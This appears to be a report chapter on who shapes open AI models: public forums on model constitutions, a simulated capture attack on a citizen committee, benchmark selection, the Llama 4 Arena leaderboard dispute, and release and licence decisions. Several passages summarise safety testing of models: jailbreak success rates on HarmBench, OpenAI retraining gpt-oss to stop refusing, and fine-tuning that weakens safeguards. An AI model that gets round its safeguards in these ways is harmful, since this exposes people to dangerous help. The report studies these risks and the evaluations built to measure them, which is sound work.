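In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read background material, discussed proposals in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. They considered, for example, whether a chatbot should resemble a person or remember earlier conversations. Most were willing to accept both if users knew. A second forum on AI, in 2024, asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user.

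Discussion makes participants' answers more informative than answers to a quick survey, because participants can learn about options they hadn't considered. The organisers chose the proposals, though, and Meta wasn't bound by the results. Stanford's analysis measures how participants' opinions changed but doesn't connect those opinions to a rule or a training run for Llama.

Meta's researchers later collected preferences that a developer can use directly in training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. This is a problem for ordinary preference data, because people can't express a different outlook by choosing between answers that all reflect the same one.

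They solved this by prompting a model for answers that reflected different values. They then gathered nearly 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in the five countries and published them as Community Alignment. For Llama 2, by contrast, Meta had selected annotators who agreed with its own standards. The new approach also avoided the main weakness of the Swiss survey by offering people real alternatives. However, participants had no vote on how developers would combine their choices. A developer could train on the average, which would favour the majority, or build separate versions for people with different values.

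| Process | Who took part | What they were asked | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Charter survey | 163 Swiss residents | How far chatbots should follow 11 finished articles | Apertus learned from the charter, but no reported change came from the answers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | To propose principles and vote on them | A test version of Claude, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
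| Meta's 2023 forum on AI | 1,545 people in four countries | To discuss and rate proposals about chatbots | The published results identify no change to Llama |
| Community Alignment | More than 3,000 people in five countries | To choose between answers with different values | Experimental models, with the data free for others to use |

Anthropic's experiment was the only one in which participants wrote principles and saw a model trained on them. That model was a research version of a closed product, so participants couldn't download it or keep using it afterwards.

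### Living constitutions keep a record of disagreement

None of these processes has a good way to handle a lasting disagreement. Anthropic's organisers left disputed principles out, and the Apertus team reported a single level of agreement for each article. In November 2026, Beltoft and colleagues proposed writing the disagreement into the constitution. Using Denmark as their example, they suggest that citizens propose and challenge provisions while a committee of citizens and developers decides. Each provision would have one of three labels:

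- Settled: the committee has agreed on a text, and nobody has a serious objection. Most provisions should be in this group, including basic human rights.
- Contested: informed people acting in good faith still disagree, and their views follow their social position. The constitution contains a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing.
- Underdetermined: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example when a model operates in countries with conflicting laws.

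A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than facts, survives informed discussion, and comes from an identifiable group rather than a few individuals. Whoever asks for the label has to show that all three conditions are met. The same committee writes every version, because the minority's version might otherwise be less well drafted. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can make a minority version the main one.

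The Swiss charter's clause on gradual change could plausibly have a minority version. The main version would keep the preference for gradual change, while the minority version would tell the model to treat gradual and radical reform alike. The Swiss survey couldn't establish whether this was justified, because the published results cover whole articles and don't break down the answers by social group.

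The labels would also require a change in training. The Apertus method gives each answer one score, so a judge with two conflicting versions of a clause would have to merge them or follow one. The team could score answers under each version separately and let users choose between the resulting models, or reward answers that present both positions fairly. Beltoft and colleagues leave this choice to those who train and deploy the model, who therefore have a good deal of control over how much influence a minority version has.

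The proposal can't fully settle where the first committee's authority comes from, because someone has to choose its members and voting rules before any legitimate committee exists. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this and ask the designers to be open about their mandate. The Apertus team faced the same problem when it wrote the first charter. A reasonable answer is to treat a first draft as temporary, though this becomes less convincing if no revision follows.

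### Testing the committee against bad actors

One objection to opening a constitution to the public is that hostile groups could take it over. Beltoft and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. By default, developers hold 25 seats, and citizens drawn by lot hold the other 25. The committee keeps the same members for 100 rounds, with 20 new proposals in each.

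Some of the citizens are malevolent. In a capture attack, they propose harmful provisions. In a dilution attack, they overload the committee by claiming that every provision they review is contested. A third condition mixes the two attacks. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as successful if at most 10 percent of the constitution's provisions were harmful. The robustness threshold is the largest share of malevolent citizens at which at least 95 percent of runs succeeded.

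| Attack | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|
| Capture | 0.55 |
| Mixed | 0.65 |
| Dilution | 0.80 |

When a committee of 50 votes on a harmful proposal, a corrupt member votes for it 95 percent of the time. An honest member recognises the harm 85 percent of the time and votes for the proposal by mistake the other 15 percent. With *c* corrupt members, the expected number of votes in favour is 0.95*c* + 0.15(50 − *c*), and the proposal needs 25 to pass.

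If 25 members are corrupt, they contribute 23.75 expected votes and the honest members add 3.75, for a total of 27.5, so the proposal would usually pass. If 14 are corrupt, the expected total is 18.7 votes, 13.3 from corrupt members and 5.4 from honest ones, and the proposal would usually fail. The break-even point is about 22 corrupt members.

When 55 percent of citizens are malevolent, a 25-seat committee will have about 14 corrupt members on average (55 percent of 25 is 13.75). A committee with 14 is fairly safe, but the threshold is low because members are drawn at random and some committees end up with more. By a rough calculation from the same probabilities, 18 corrupt members would let through enough harmful proposals to break the 10 percent limit, and about 6 percent of draws would produce a committee at least that bad. Since the members never change, one unlucky draw spoils the whole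 run. An obvious test would be to replace some of them every few rounds.

Dilution does harm by delaying review. On average, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end of a dilution run, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40 percent of harmless proposals made it into the constitution. But the committee also fell behind when every citizen was honest, leaving 465 items in the queue and admitting 77 percent of harmless proposals. It could review only 20 items per round, and the proposals alone filled that quota. A real project would need to pay for enough committee time, or people who took part in good faith would never get an answer.

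Beltoft and colleagues also assumed that no developer was malevolent, so replacing citizens, who might be, with developers was bound to make the simulated committee look safer. When at least 75 percent of citizens were malevolent, the typical share of harmless provisions was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58 percent if they held half and 100 percent if they held three quarters. If the researchers had assumed honest citizens and corrupt developers, the same model would have appeared to support giving citizens more seats. They recognise that more seats for developers mean less power for citizens, but the simulation can't determine how much power citizens should give up for safety.

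A further limit, which matters more for value-laden choices, is that every provision in the simulation has a hidden label of harmful or harmless, and honest members usually identify it correctly. Real committees would argue about provisions on abortion or immigration, which have no such label. The results are useful for understanding sabotage and the need for enough review time, but they don't show how well a committee would resolve honest disagreement.

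### Does participation have a ceiling?

Suresh and colleagues, whose 2024 paper counted preference rankings as consultation, doubt that better procedures would be enough, because they see a limit to how far affected communities can shape a general-purpose model. Participation has worked best where people know what a system is for, who will use it and how it might hurt them. For example, patients can discuss whether a hospital's scheduling tool should favour urgent cases over people who have waited longest. The developers of a general-purpose model can't name all its uses or everyone it will affect, so they can ask only about broad principles. A larger sample would make the group more representative, but the questions would still be broad.

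One proposal would add a layer between the base model and its individual uses. People in one field, such as clinical care, journalism or finance, would develop shared data, tests and rules, and perhaps a version of the model for that field. Each hospital or newsroom would then involve the people affected by its own application. For example, nurses and patients could settle common questions once, and every hospital could build on the result.

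The Swiss survey fits this argument well. Almost everyone agreed with broad principles such as preventing harm, but the team learned little about what the model should do in a difficult case. Meta's forum asked more specific questions about memory and human-like behaviour, but participants still had to think about chatbots in general.

Other cases suggest that public input can achieve more than Suresh and colleagues allow. Collective Constitutional AI used broad principles and still produced a measurably less biased model. BigScience's native speakers set filters for the base model's training text, and could do it well because they saw which pages each setting would remove. How specific a question is may therefore matter more than the layer at which it is asked.

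Open weights make the middle layer much easier to build. A group of Swiss hospitals could work with patients and doctors to rewrite the article on professional boundaries in Apertus's charter, then train the model on the result. Under the current text, the model gives background information and refers people to a professional instead of advising on their case. Doctors might want it to discuss a specific patient with them, while patients might want clearer warnings than the charter requires. Such a group could probably afford the charter stage, which takes 128 processors two hours, and the team has published the recipe.

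Like SEA-LION's regional partners, such a group could shape the added text and tuning but not the original corpus. A group in this position can rewrite a refusal rule with fairly little work, but it can't easily add knowledge that the base model never learned.

Building a separate model for each field doesn't guarantee that the people affected will have power. A hospital association could write the rules for its field without asking any patients, much as a developer can for a general model. Each field would still need to settle who can propose a rule and who can block it. Public AI reports that the Swiss initiative plans to explore versions of Apertus for law, climate, health and education. The initiative could ask patients or teachers to decide cases they know about, and agree in advance to put their decisions into the charter for that version.

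## Who chooses the evaluations

A team training a model spends much more time looking at test scores than at the constitution that describes how the model should behave. The people who pick the tests influence what the team tries to improve and, later, how others compare the finished model with other models.

### Steering a model and advertising it

Developers use benchmarks during development to compare versions of a model and keep the ones that score better. At release, they publish scores to persuade people to use the model.

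Ai2 chose Olmo 3's training mix by predicted test scores. The Olmo 3 technical report describes a separate set of tests for decisions about the final training run. The full suite has more than four times as many benchmarks as the one for OLMo 2, and Ai2 now tracks mathematics and coding scores during pretraining. Once a team tracks coding, it counts any change that improves coding as progress, but it won't notice a change that makes the model better at writing condolence letters unless somebody has written a test for that.

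Meta chose which benchmarks to list when it advertised Llama 4. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), says the Scout model beat three rivals from Google and Mistral "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks". Familiar tests make models easier to compare, but readers can't tell whether Meta ran others and left them out.

### Two models in opposite order

The Apertus team tested its 8-billion-parameter base model against Ai2's OLMo 2 7B on several benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge. These are four of the results, in percent:

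| Test | Languages used | Apertus 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE V1 | 44 | 54.8 | 33.8 |
| INCLUDE V2 | 45 more | 37.3 | 30.6 |
| *Average of the two* | | *46.1* | *32.2* |
| CulturalBench | English | 55.2 | 69.5 |
| BLEnD | English | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| *Average of the two* | | *63.7* | *71.4* |

INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in local languages, and many of its questions come from school and professional exams. Its lead author, Angelika Romanou, belongs to the Apertus core team, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues list the benchmark among the project's related publications. CulturalBench, led by a group at the University of Washington, covers customs in many countries. BLEnD, led by a group at KAIST in South Korea, covers everyday matters such as food and holidays. BLEnD also exists in other languages, but the Apertus team ran it only in English.

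Ai2 trained OLMo 2 mainly on English text, which probably explains most of the reversal. A model can correctly answer a question about Indonesian wedding customs in English and still fail to parse the same question in Indonesian. INCLUDE is the more useful test for an Indonesian user, while the other two might matter more to an English-speaking traveller.

The Apertus team gave equal weight to seven tests of factual knowledge, four of them multilingual, and its model scored 56.9 to OLMo's 51.6. On the three English-only tests, OLMo would have led by 67.7 to 63.0. Apertus leads OLMo only when the two INCLUDE tests count for more than about 36 percent of a combined score.

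The English result is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of the gap comes from CulturalBench. After post-training, the two models tied on that test at 72.8, and Apertus led 68.2 to 66.8 on the English pair. Post-training is unlikely to have taught Apertus that much about customs. More likely, the post-trained model handled the questions better, or the change in how the team ran the test affected the scores.

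### OLMES and the details behind a score

How a team runs a test can change a model's score by more than the difference between two generations of the model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4 and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2. In Meta's documentation, they scored 67.6 and 78.6.

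The main difference was the format. Meta gave the model a question with lettered answers and had it choose a letter. The leaderboard gave it only the question, then measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer. Testers often use this "cloze" format for small base models, which have trouble answering by letter.

The cloze format favours short answers, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. Some testers correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length in characters. Others calculate ln[*P*(answer given the question) / *P*(answer without the question)], which measures how much the question raised the answer's probability.

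OLMES is Ai2's published standard for these choices. It covers ten popular multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes the wording of each prompt, five worked examples to show the model, the correction for length and the number of questions to sample. The team tried the corrections on 15 models and gave its reasons for each decision. All six authors worked at Ai2, which had its own models to test, but anyone can rerun the tests and challenge a setting. The standard makes scores comparable, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether ten English benchmarks are the right ones.

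### How each project chose its tests

A test score is also less informative if developers have spent months tuning the model to that test. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 says it kept some tests out of development and ran them on OLMo 2 only after release. It urges other developers to declare which tests they used to make development decisions and which they held back.

| Project | Who chose the tests | Protection against tuning to them |
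|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Volunteers in BigScience's evaluation groups | They didn't use models to refine the wording of their prompts |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2's staff | Four held-out benchmarks |
| Apertus | The research team, including authors of some of the tests | Six held-out benchmarks |
| Llama 4 | Meta's staff | The announcement names no held-out tests |

BigScience's volunteers had the widest involvement but limited influence over the design. The project's *BLOOM* paper describes how the group that chose the model's architecture compared candidates mainly on English tasks, although the model was meant to be multilingual. Many of the other evaluations took place after the model's main features were fixed.

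The Apertus team's held-out tests cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They don't cover cultural knowledge, where the team reports that its smaller model leads fully open rivals, so they can't confirm that lead. On the held-out tests, OLMo 2 7B averaged 47.1 and the smaller Apertus model averaged 45.1. One of the six tests is a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems that the team had already used in its ordinary evaluations.

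The team's benchmarks covered 94 languages. The pretraining corpus has text in 1,811, so about 95 percent of them went untested.

### SwitzerlandQA

The Apertus team wrote its own benchmark, SwitzerlandQA, because no existing one measured how much its model knew about Switzerland. It has 9,167 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages: German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. The questions cover geography, history, social life, politics and insurance, with at least 200 for each of the 26 cantons.

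The team took questions from naturalisation exams where it could and asked cantonal culture departments for material. It drew on 107 official sources in total. When a canton had too few questions, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write more from official documents. It translated the questions automatically and checked samples. The team warns that the Romansh version is more likely to contain errors.

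Naturalisation exams contain what the authorities want a new citizen to know, so officials had considerable influence over what counts as knowing Switzerland, even though they didn't design the evaluation. Immigrants who have lived in the country for years might have added questions about finding a flat or having a foreign diploma recognised.

The team wrote its own benchmark, but its models did not get the top score on it. The larger Apertus base model scored 60.2, below the smaller one (62.1) and OLMo 2 32B (62.4). Post-training raised its score to 67.2, ahead of OLMo but behind Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (74.3). The team's decision to publish these figures makes the rest of its results easier to trust.

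### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. If one model scores *d* points more than another, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 100-point lead, the expected share is about 64 percent.

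When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised in a post a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. The programmer Simon Willison copied the post to his blog.

Arena's operators responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gave its rank as 32nd.

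Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. These points reasonably defend the submission but only weakly justify the advertising, since most readers would expect to be able to download the model that earned the score.

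Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what Arena's operators had found.

### Private tests and who gets the votes

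Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in a single month before the release. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. The abstract of the later conference version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

When a developer tests many variants and publishes the best score, that score reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

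In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated a smaller effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. It didn't dispute the count of 27. New votes do correct for luck, but they can't correct for a version built to please voters, because later voters will probably like it too.

The two sides also argued about who benefits from the votes, which developers can use as training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models received 61.4 percent of the data, 83 open-weight models received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open models received 8.9 percent. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9 percent. The two open groups in the estimate add up to 38.6 percent, so most of this disagreement is about which models to call open.

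To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The gain on the live site could therefore be smaller, but the experiment is good evidence that the data helps with the kind of prompts Arena users write.

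Most of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and one was at Ai2. They disclosed that their study grew out of Cohere's experience submitting models. The operators said private testing was open to everyone and had never been secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, had published a policy that allowed anonymous tests with private results. But readers of the policy could not tell how many variants each company was testing.

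### What has changed at Arena

Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena lists only publicly available models. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Under these rules, Meta couldn't have kept a score for its unreleased chat version.

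Arena now also publishes a list of retired models, as its critics had asked. According to Singh and colleagues, it had previously dropped 205 of the 243 models silently, and 64 percent of those were open-weight or fully open. Companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw them. Arena has not adopted the critics' proposals to publish every private score or to limit testing to three variants at a time.

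Arena has become a large business selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported annualised revenue of $100 million from this service in June. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These figures don't prove bias, but Arena now has a financial reason to keep large developers happy.

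Users' votes determine Arena's public ranking, but Arena decides how often voters see each model. Arena also tells users that they can directly influence which unreleased models move forward, though a company that receives private results can ignore them.

### EleutherAI's test harness

Many developers run benchmarks with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a testing library that its core team controls. Developers who use the default settings, as the Apertus team did for its base models, accept EleutherAI's judgement about how to run each test.

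These settings can change a model's score. Gu and colleagues found that correcting for an answer's length in characters, a method the harness supports, gave all 15 models they tested their best cloze scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On OpenBookQA, a science test, all 15 did best with the correction based on the answer's probability without the question. Using the same correction for every benchmark would have lowered some scores for purely technical reasons.

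Developers who disagree with EleutherAI can copy its software and change it. The Apertus team added missing benchmarks to its own copy, along with filters that help it read small models' answers. Copying limits EleutherAI's control, but results from a modified copy are harder to compare with everyone else's. The official version matters more to people who have written a new test, because thousands of developers can run the test without extra work once it is accepted.

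### Can the authors of a community benchmark change a model?

AfroBench combines existing tests for 64 African languages, and its authors include members of Masakhane. They can show that a model does badly in Yoruba or Wolof, and the publicity may embarrass its developer. But they have no position at Meta or Ai2 that would let them request more Yoruba text, and neither organization has to withhold a model that does badly on the tests.

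Some of the researchers behind INCLUDE had more influence over Apertus because they were also building it. Romanou could take part in decisions about the model as well as measure the result. The contributors in other countries who collected exam questions influenced how the team judged its model, but they couldn't decide what the team did about a poor score.

AI Singapore both trains the SEA-LION models and maintains SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. If a version of SEA-LION does badly in Thai, the institute can change the next one. This makes SEA-HELM more useful for development but a less independent measure of SEA-LION.

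AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, built MILU, a test that any developer can use, from exam questions in 11 Indian languages. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts on IndQA, a test released in 2025 with questions about culture and daily life in 12 languages. The experts' work can affect OpenAI's models quickly because OpenAI owns the test. But OpenAI decides how much a low score matters, and the experts can't require it to fix one.

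Community authors must also decide whether to publish their questions. Developers can use published questions to improve a model, but the answers may end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. Keeping the questions secret protects the scores but gives developers less to work with. Authors could publish half and let an independent group hold the rest.

A developer could give these authors a binding say by agreeing, before training, not to release a model that scores worse than its predecessor in a language such as Yoruba unless the authors accept its explanation for the drop. Test results had binding consequences in the South Korean contest, but a ministry set the rules. None of the four main projects has announced such an agreement with a community group.

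### Who defines the safety tests

Safety tests involve the same choices, but people also disagree about what counts as harm. The Apertus team relied mostly on English-language benchmarks written by American researchers, covering social bias, toxic language and dangerous requests. For one toxicity test, the team used a tenth of the prompts and had Llama Guard, a Meta model, judge the answers, so Meta's idea of toxicity helped determine how safe the Swiss model appeared.

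The team also used LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, including Arabic, Czech and Thai, but none of Switzerland's four national languages. BigScience left a similar gap by testing BLOOM for social bias only in English and French.

The choice of which attacks to count can change how a model compares with others. On HarmBench, the larger Apertus model gave harmful answers in 31.9 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for OLMo 2 32B. On direct requests, without tricks to get around a refusal, the figures were almost equal, at 10.3 and 9.7 percent. The Apertus team says it deliberately didn't try to make the model resist such tricks, because anyone can train the protections out of an open-weight model. It leaves that job to filters added by whoever deploys the model. This is defensible, but it shifts work onto small organisations that may not have the skills for it.

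The team also tried to derive tests from its charter. It gave Qwen3-32B, its judge during training, the section on preventing harm and asked it to identify kinds of harmful behaviour. Qwen listed nine, including discrimination, exploitation and dangerous misinformation, then wrote scenarios and prompts for each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they don't endorse the generated material and that it has no cases where excessive caution would block a legitimate activity. A model that refused everything could therefore do well on it.

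Swiss residents had approved the charter's articles on harm, but nobody asked them to write or check these scenarios. A nurse or a social worker could have written better scenarios and added ordinary requests that the model should answer.

Finally, team members tested the released models by hand for risks such as medical disinformation and help with weapons. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought would have justified a delay. They also set up a public page where anyone can report a dangerous or faulty answer, but the team decides which reports become tests and how serious a failure has to be before they change the model.

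## Who decides on release and licence terms

The developer of a finished model decides whether to publish the weights, what else to publish with them, and what users may do with the model. A developer can be permissive on one of these and restrictive on another. OpenAI lets people use gpt-oss for almost any purpose but withholds its training data. BigScience documented most of what went into BLOOM but forbade 13 kinds of use.

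### Why a release can't be reversed

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can quickly correct it for everyone, because every request goes through computers the company controls. Published weights are ordinary files, so the developer can delete them from Hugging Face but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them, and those people can pass on copies.

In 2023, Meta meant to share the weights of the first Llama only with researchers who applied for them, but within about a week of the release someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept circulating.

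The other two decisions are easier to correct, at least when the correction makes the release more open. A developer can publish training data a year after the weights, or relax a licence that turns out to be too strict, but it usually can't tighten the terms for people who already hold a copy under the old ones.

Users can also weaken or remove a published model's safety tuning, sometimes without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users weakened a model's safeguards while training it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to show the damage. The developer's refusal rules are therefore only a starting point. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, companies that favour open weights concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

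A developer that is unsure whether to release a model's weights has reason to wait, because it can still publish them later. But waiting deprives people who would have used the model, and it achieves less if someone else is about to publish a similar one. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If that gap holds, a single company that withholds its weights only delays the spread of a dangerous skill by months.

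### OpenAI's review of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, on 5 August 2025. Because users would be able to retrain the models, testing only the finished version would have been of little use. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the larger model as an attacker might, first to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as it could on biology problems and hacking exercises.

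OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers. The retrained model generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger threshold. It did slightly better than the other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI judged that this added little to what people could already download.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the threshold. Under the company's rules, the group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision. Outside experts, including the testing organisation METR, also reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI acted on about half of their recommendations. The outside reviewers could improve the evidence but had no power to stop the release.

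Comparing a model's risk with that of other open-weight models makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. The comparison works less well over a series of releases. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every model can pass, and after ten releases the total increase in danger may be more than any developer would have approved in a single step.

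### Meta's policy in late 2026

Meta now decides model by model. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported. By August 2026 he was arguing that the biggest risk was one entity having too much control over AI. On 10 August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, and Muse Spark Open followed in October under stricter terms. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta also had a commercial motive, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and openness would set it apart.

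Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in its second version, identifies the people who approve a release. The framework covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over an AI system. The process has four main steps:

1. Staff test the model, typically before adding safeguards, and consult outside experts where Meta considers it appropriate.
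2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level, which determines the safeguards it needs.
3. Staff add the safeguards and assess the risk that remains.
4. The Chief AI Officer or the Director approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

Alexandr Wang is the Chief AI Officer. The framework gives the company's board of directors general oversight of products and compliance, but no vote on individual releases.

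By October Meta was citing the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which appears to be a renamed version of its earlier framework. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model met the thresholds for release and had received extra safety training because its weights would be open. Meta's promised fuller report can still help people who use the model, but it comes too late for anyone who would have objected to the release.

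Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The power to approve the criteria would give the board a binding say, but its reviews might not be binding unless it can stop a release before publication. Meta's October announcement doesn't mention the board. The board's independence also depends on who can replace its members, and Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

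### Who wrote the licences

Licence terms divide the four main projects more clearly than their release decisions do.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions | Who wrote the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience RAIL | 13 forbidden uses, which also apply to adapted versions | Volunteers in the project's legal and ethics group |
| Llama | Llama community licence | A naming rule, a limit for very large firms and a use policy | Meta |
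| OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices when passing on copies | The Apache Software Foundation, in 2004 |
| Apertus | Apache 2.0, with a separate use policy | Accept the policy before downloading | The Apache Software Foundation; the Apertus team added the policy |

BigScience's ethical charter valued both openness and responsibility without ranking them, and the licence for its model, BLOOM, was a compromise between the two. It let anyone have the weights but banned certain uses. Some of the bans are uncontroversial, such as the one on exploiting children. Others are value-laden, such as those on giving medical advice, interpreting medical results, and producing information for law enforcement or for immigration and asylum procedures. A charity that wanted to help asylum seekers fill in their applications might need a lawyer's advice on whether it could use BLOOM.

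Anyone who shares an adapted version of BLOOM has to pass on the same restrictions. Volunteers wrote these restrictions, so their rules formally apply to later versions of the model, which gives them more lasting authority than they had over most technical decisions. Other projects have since used the same type of licence.

Meta wrote the *Llama 3.2 Community License* without community involvement. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 was released must ask Meta for permission to use it, which in practice keeps the model from Meta's largest rivals. A start-up that passes 700 million after that date doesn't need permission.

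The licence also requires anyone who uses Llama to build and distribute another model to start that model's name with "Llama". The names of Ai2's Tülu 3 models, for example, start with "Llama-3.1". The rule gives Meta free advertising, but users can also see from the name whose pretraining they are relying on, which many developers don't disclose.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is part of the licence and treats anyone who uses the model as having agreed to it. The policy bans military uses, among others. It also withholds the rights to Llama 4's image-handling models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, although they may use products that others have built with these models. All the Llama 4 models handle images, so this clause, on which nobody in Europe had a vote, excludes European developers from the whole generation.

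### Why Ai2 dropped its restrictive data licence

Ai2 once applied stricter terms to its training text, releasing the first Dolma corpus in August 2023 under its own ImpACT licence. Users had to give their contact details, state how they planned to use the data, report anything they built from it and pass on the same restrictions. The licence prohibited uses such as military surveillance and disinformation.

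In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard licence that mainly requires users to give credit. It appears to have done so mainly to make the data easier to use. A university's lawyers have to study an unfamiliar licence before researchers can use the data, and a duty to pass on restrictions makes the corpus hard to combine with others. Ai2 wanted people to build on its work, and such terms discouraged them.

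In return, Ai2 gave up useful information it could have obtained under the old terms about who was using the corpus and for what. Neither licence settles the rights of the people who wrote the text, because Ai2 could license only its own work in compiling it.

### Have use restrictions been enforced?

No court appears to have enforced the use restrictions in BLOOM's or Llama's licences, and the best-known alleged breach ended without a remedy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it had no way to take the model back.

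Days later, Meta announced that American government agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use. A company that writes a restriction can waive it for whichever users it chooses, and anyone who had supported Llama because of the ban had no say.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give several reasons to doubt that use policies can be enforced:

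- American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without making sure that users see them.
- Many developers don't mention their policy in the model's documentation, so users can say they never had notice of it.
- Developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.
- Open-source licences are copyright licences, and model weights may not be protected by copyright, because copyright requires a human author.

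BigScience, the group that developed BLOOM, never became a legal entity, so it can't sue anyone in its own name. A person harmed by a forbidden use, such as a patient given bad medical advice by a BLOOM chatbot, isn't a party to the licence and would probably have to rely on other laws.

Use restrictions still affect organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital will probably obey the medical clause in BLOOM's licence, but a fraudster will ignore the clause on deception. Te Hiku Media has more control over its Māori recordings because it can refuse a company before handing anything over.

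### What 500 model cards leave out

Weights usually come with a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits and risks. Chae and colleagues selected the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for safety terms based on categories from NIST, the American standards agency, and recorded each model's licence and use policy.

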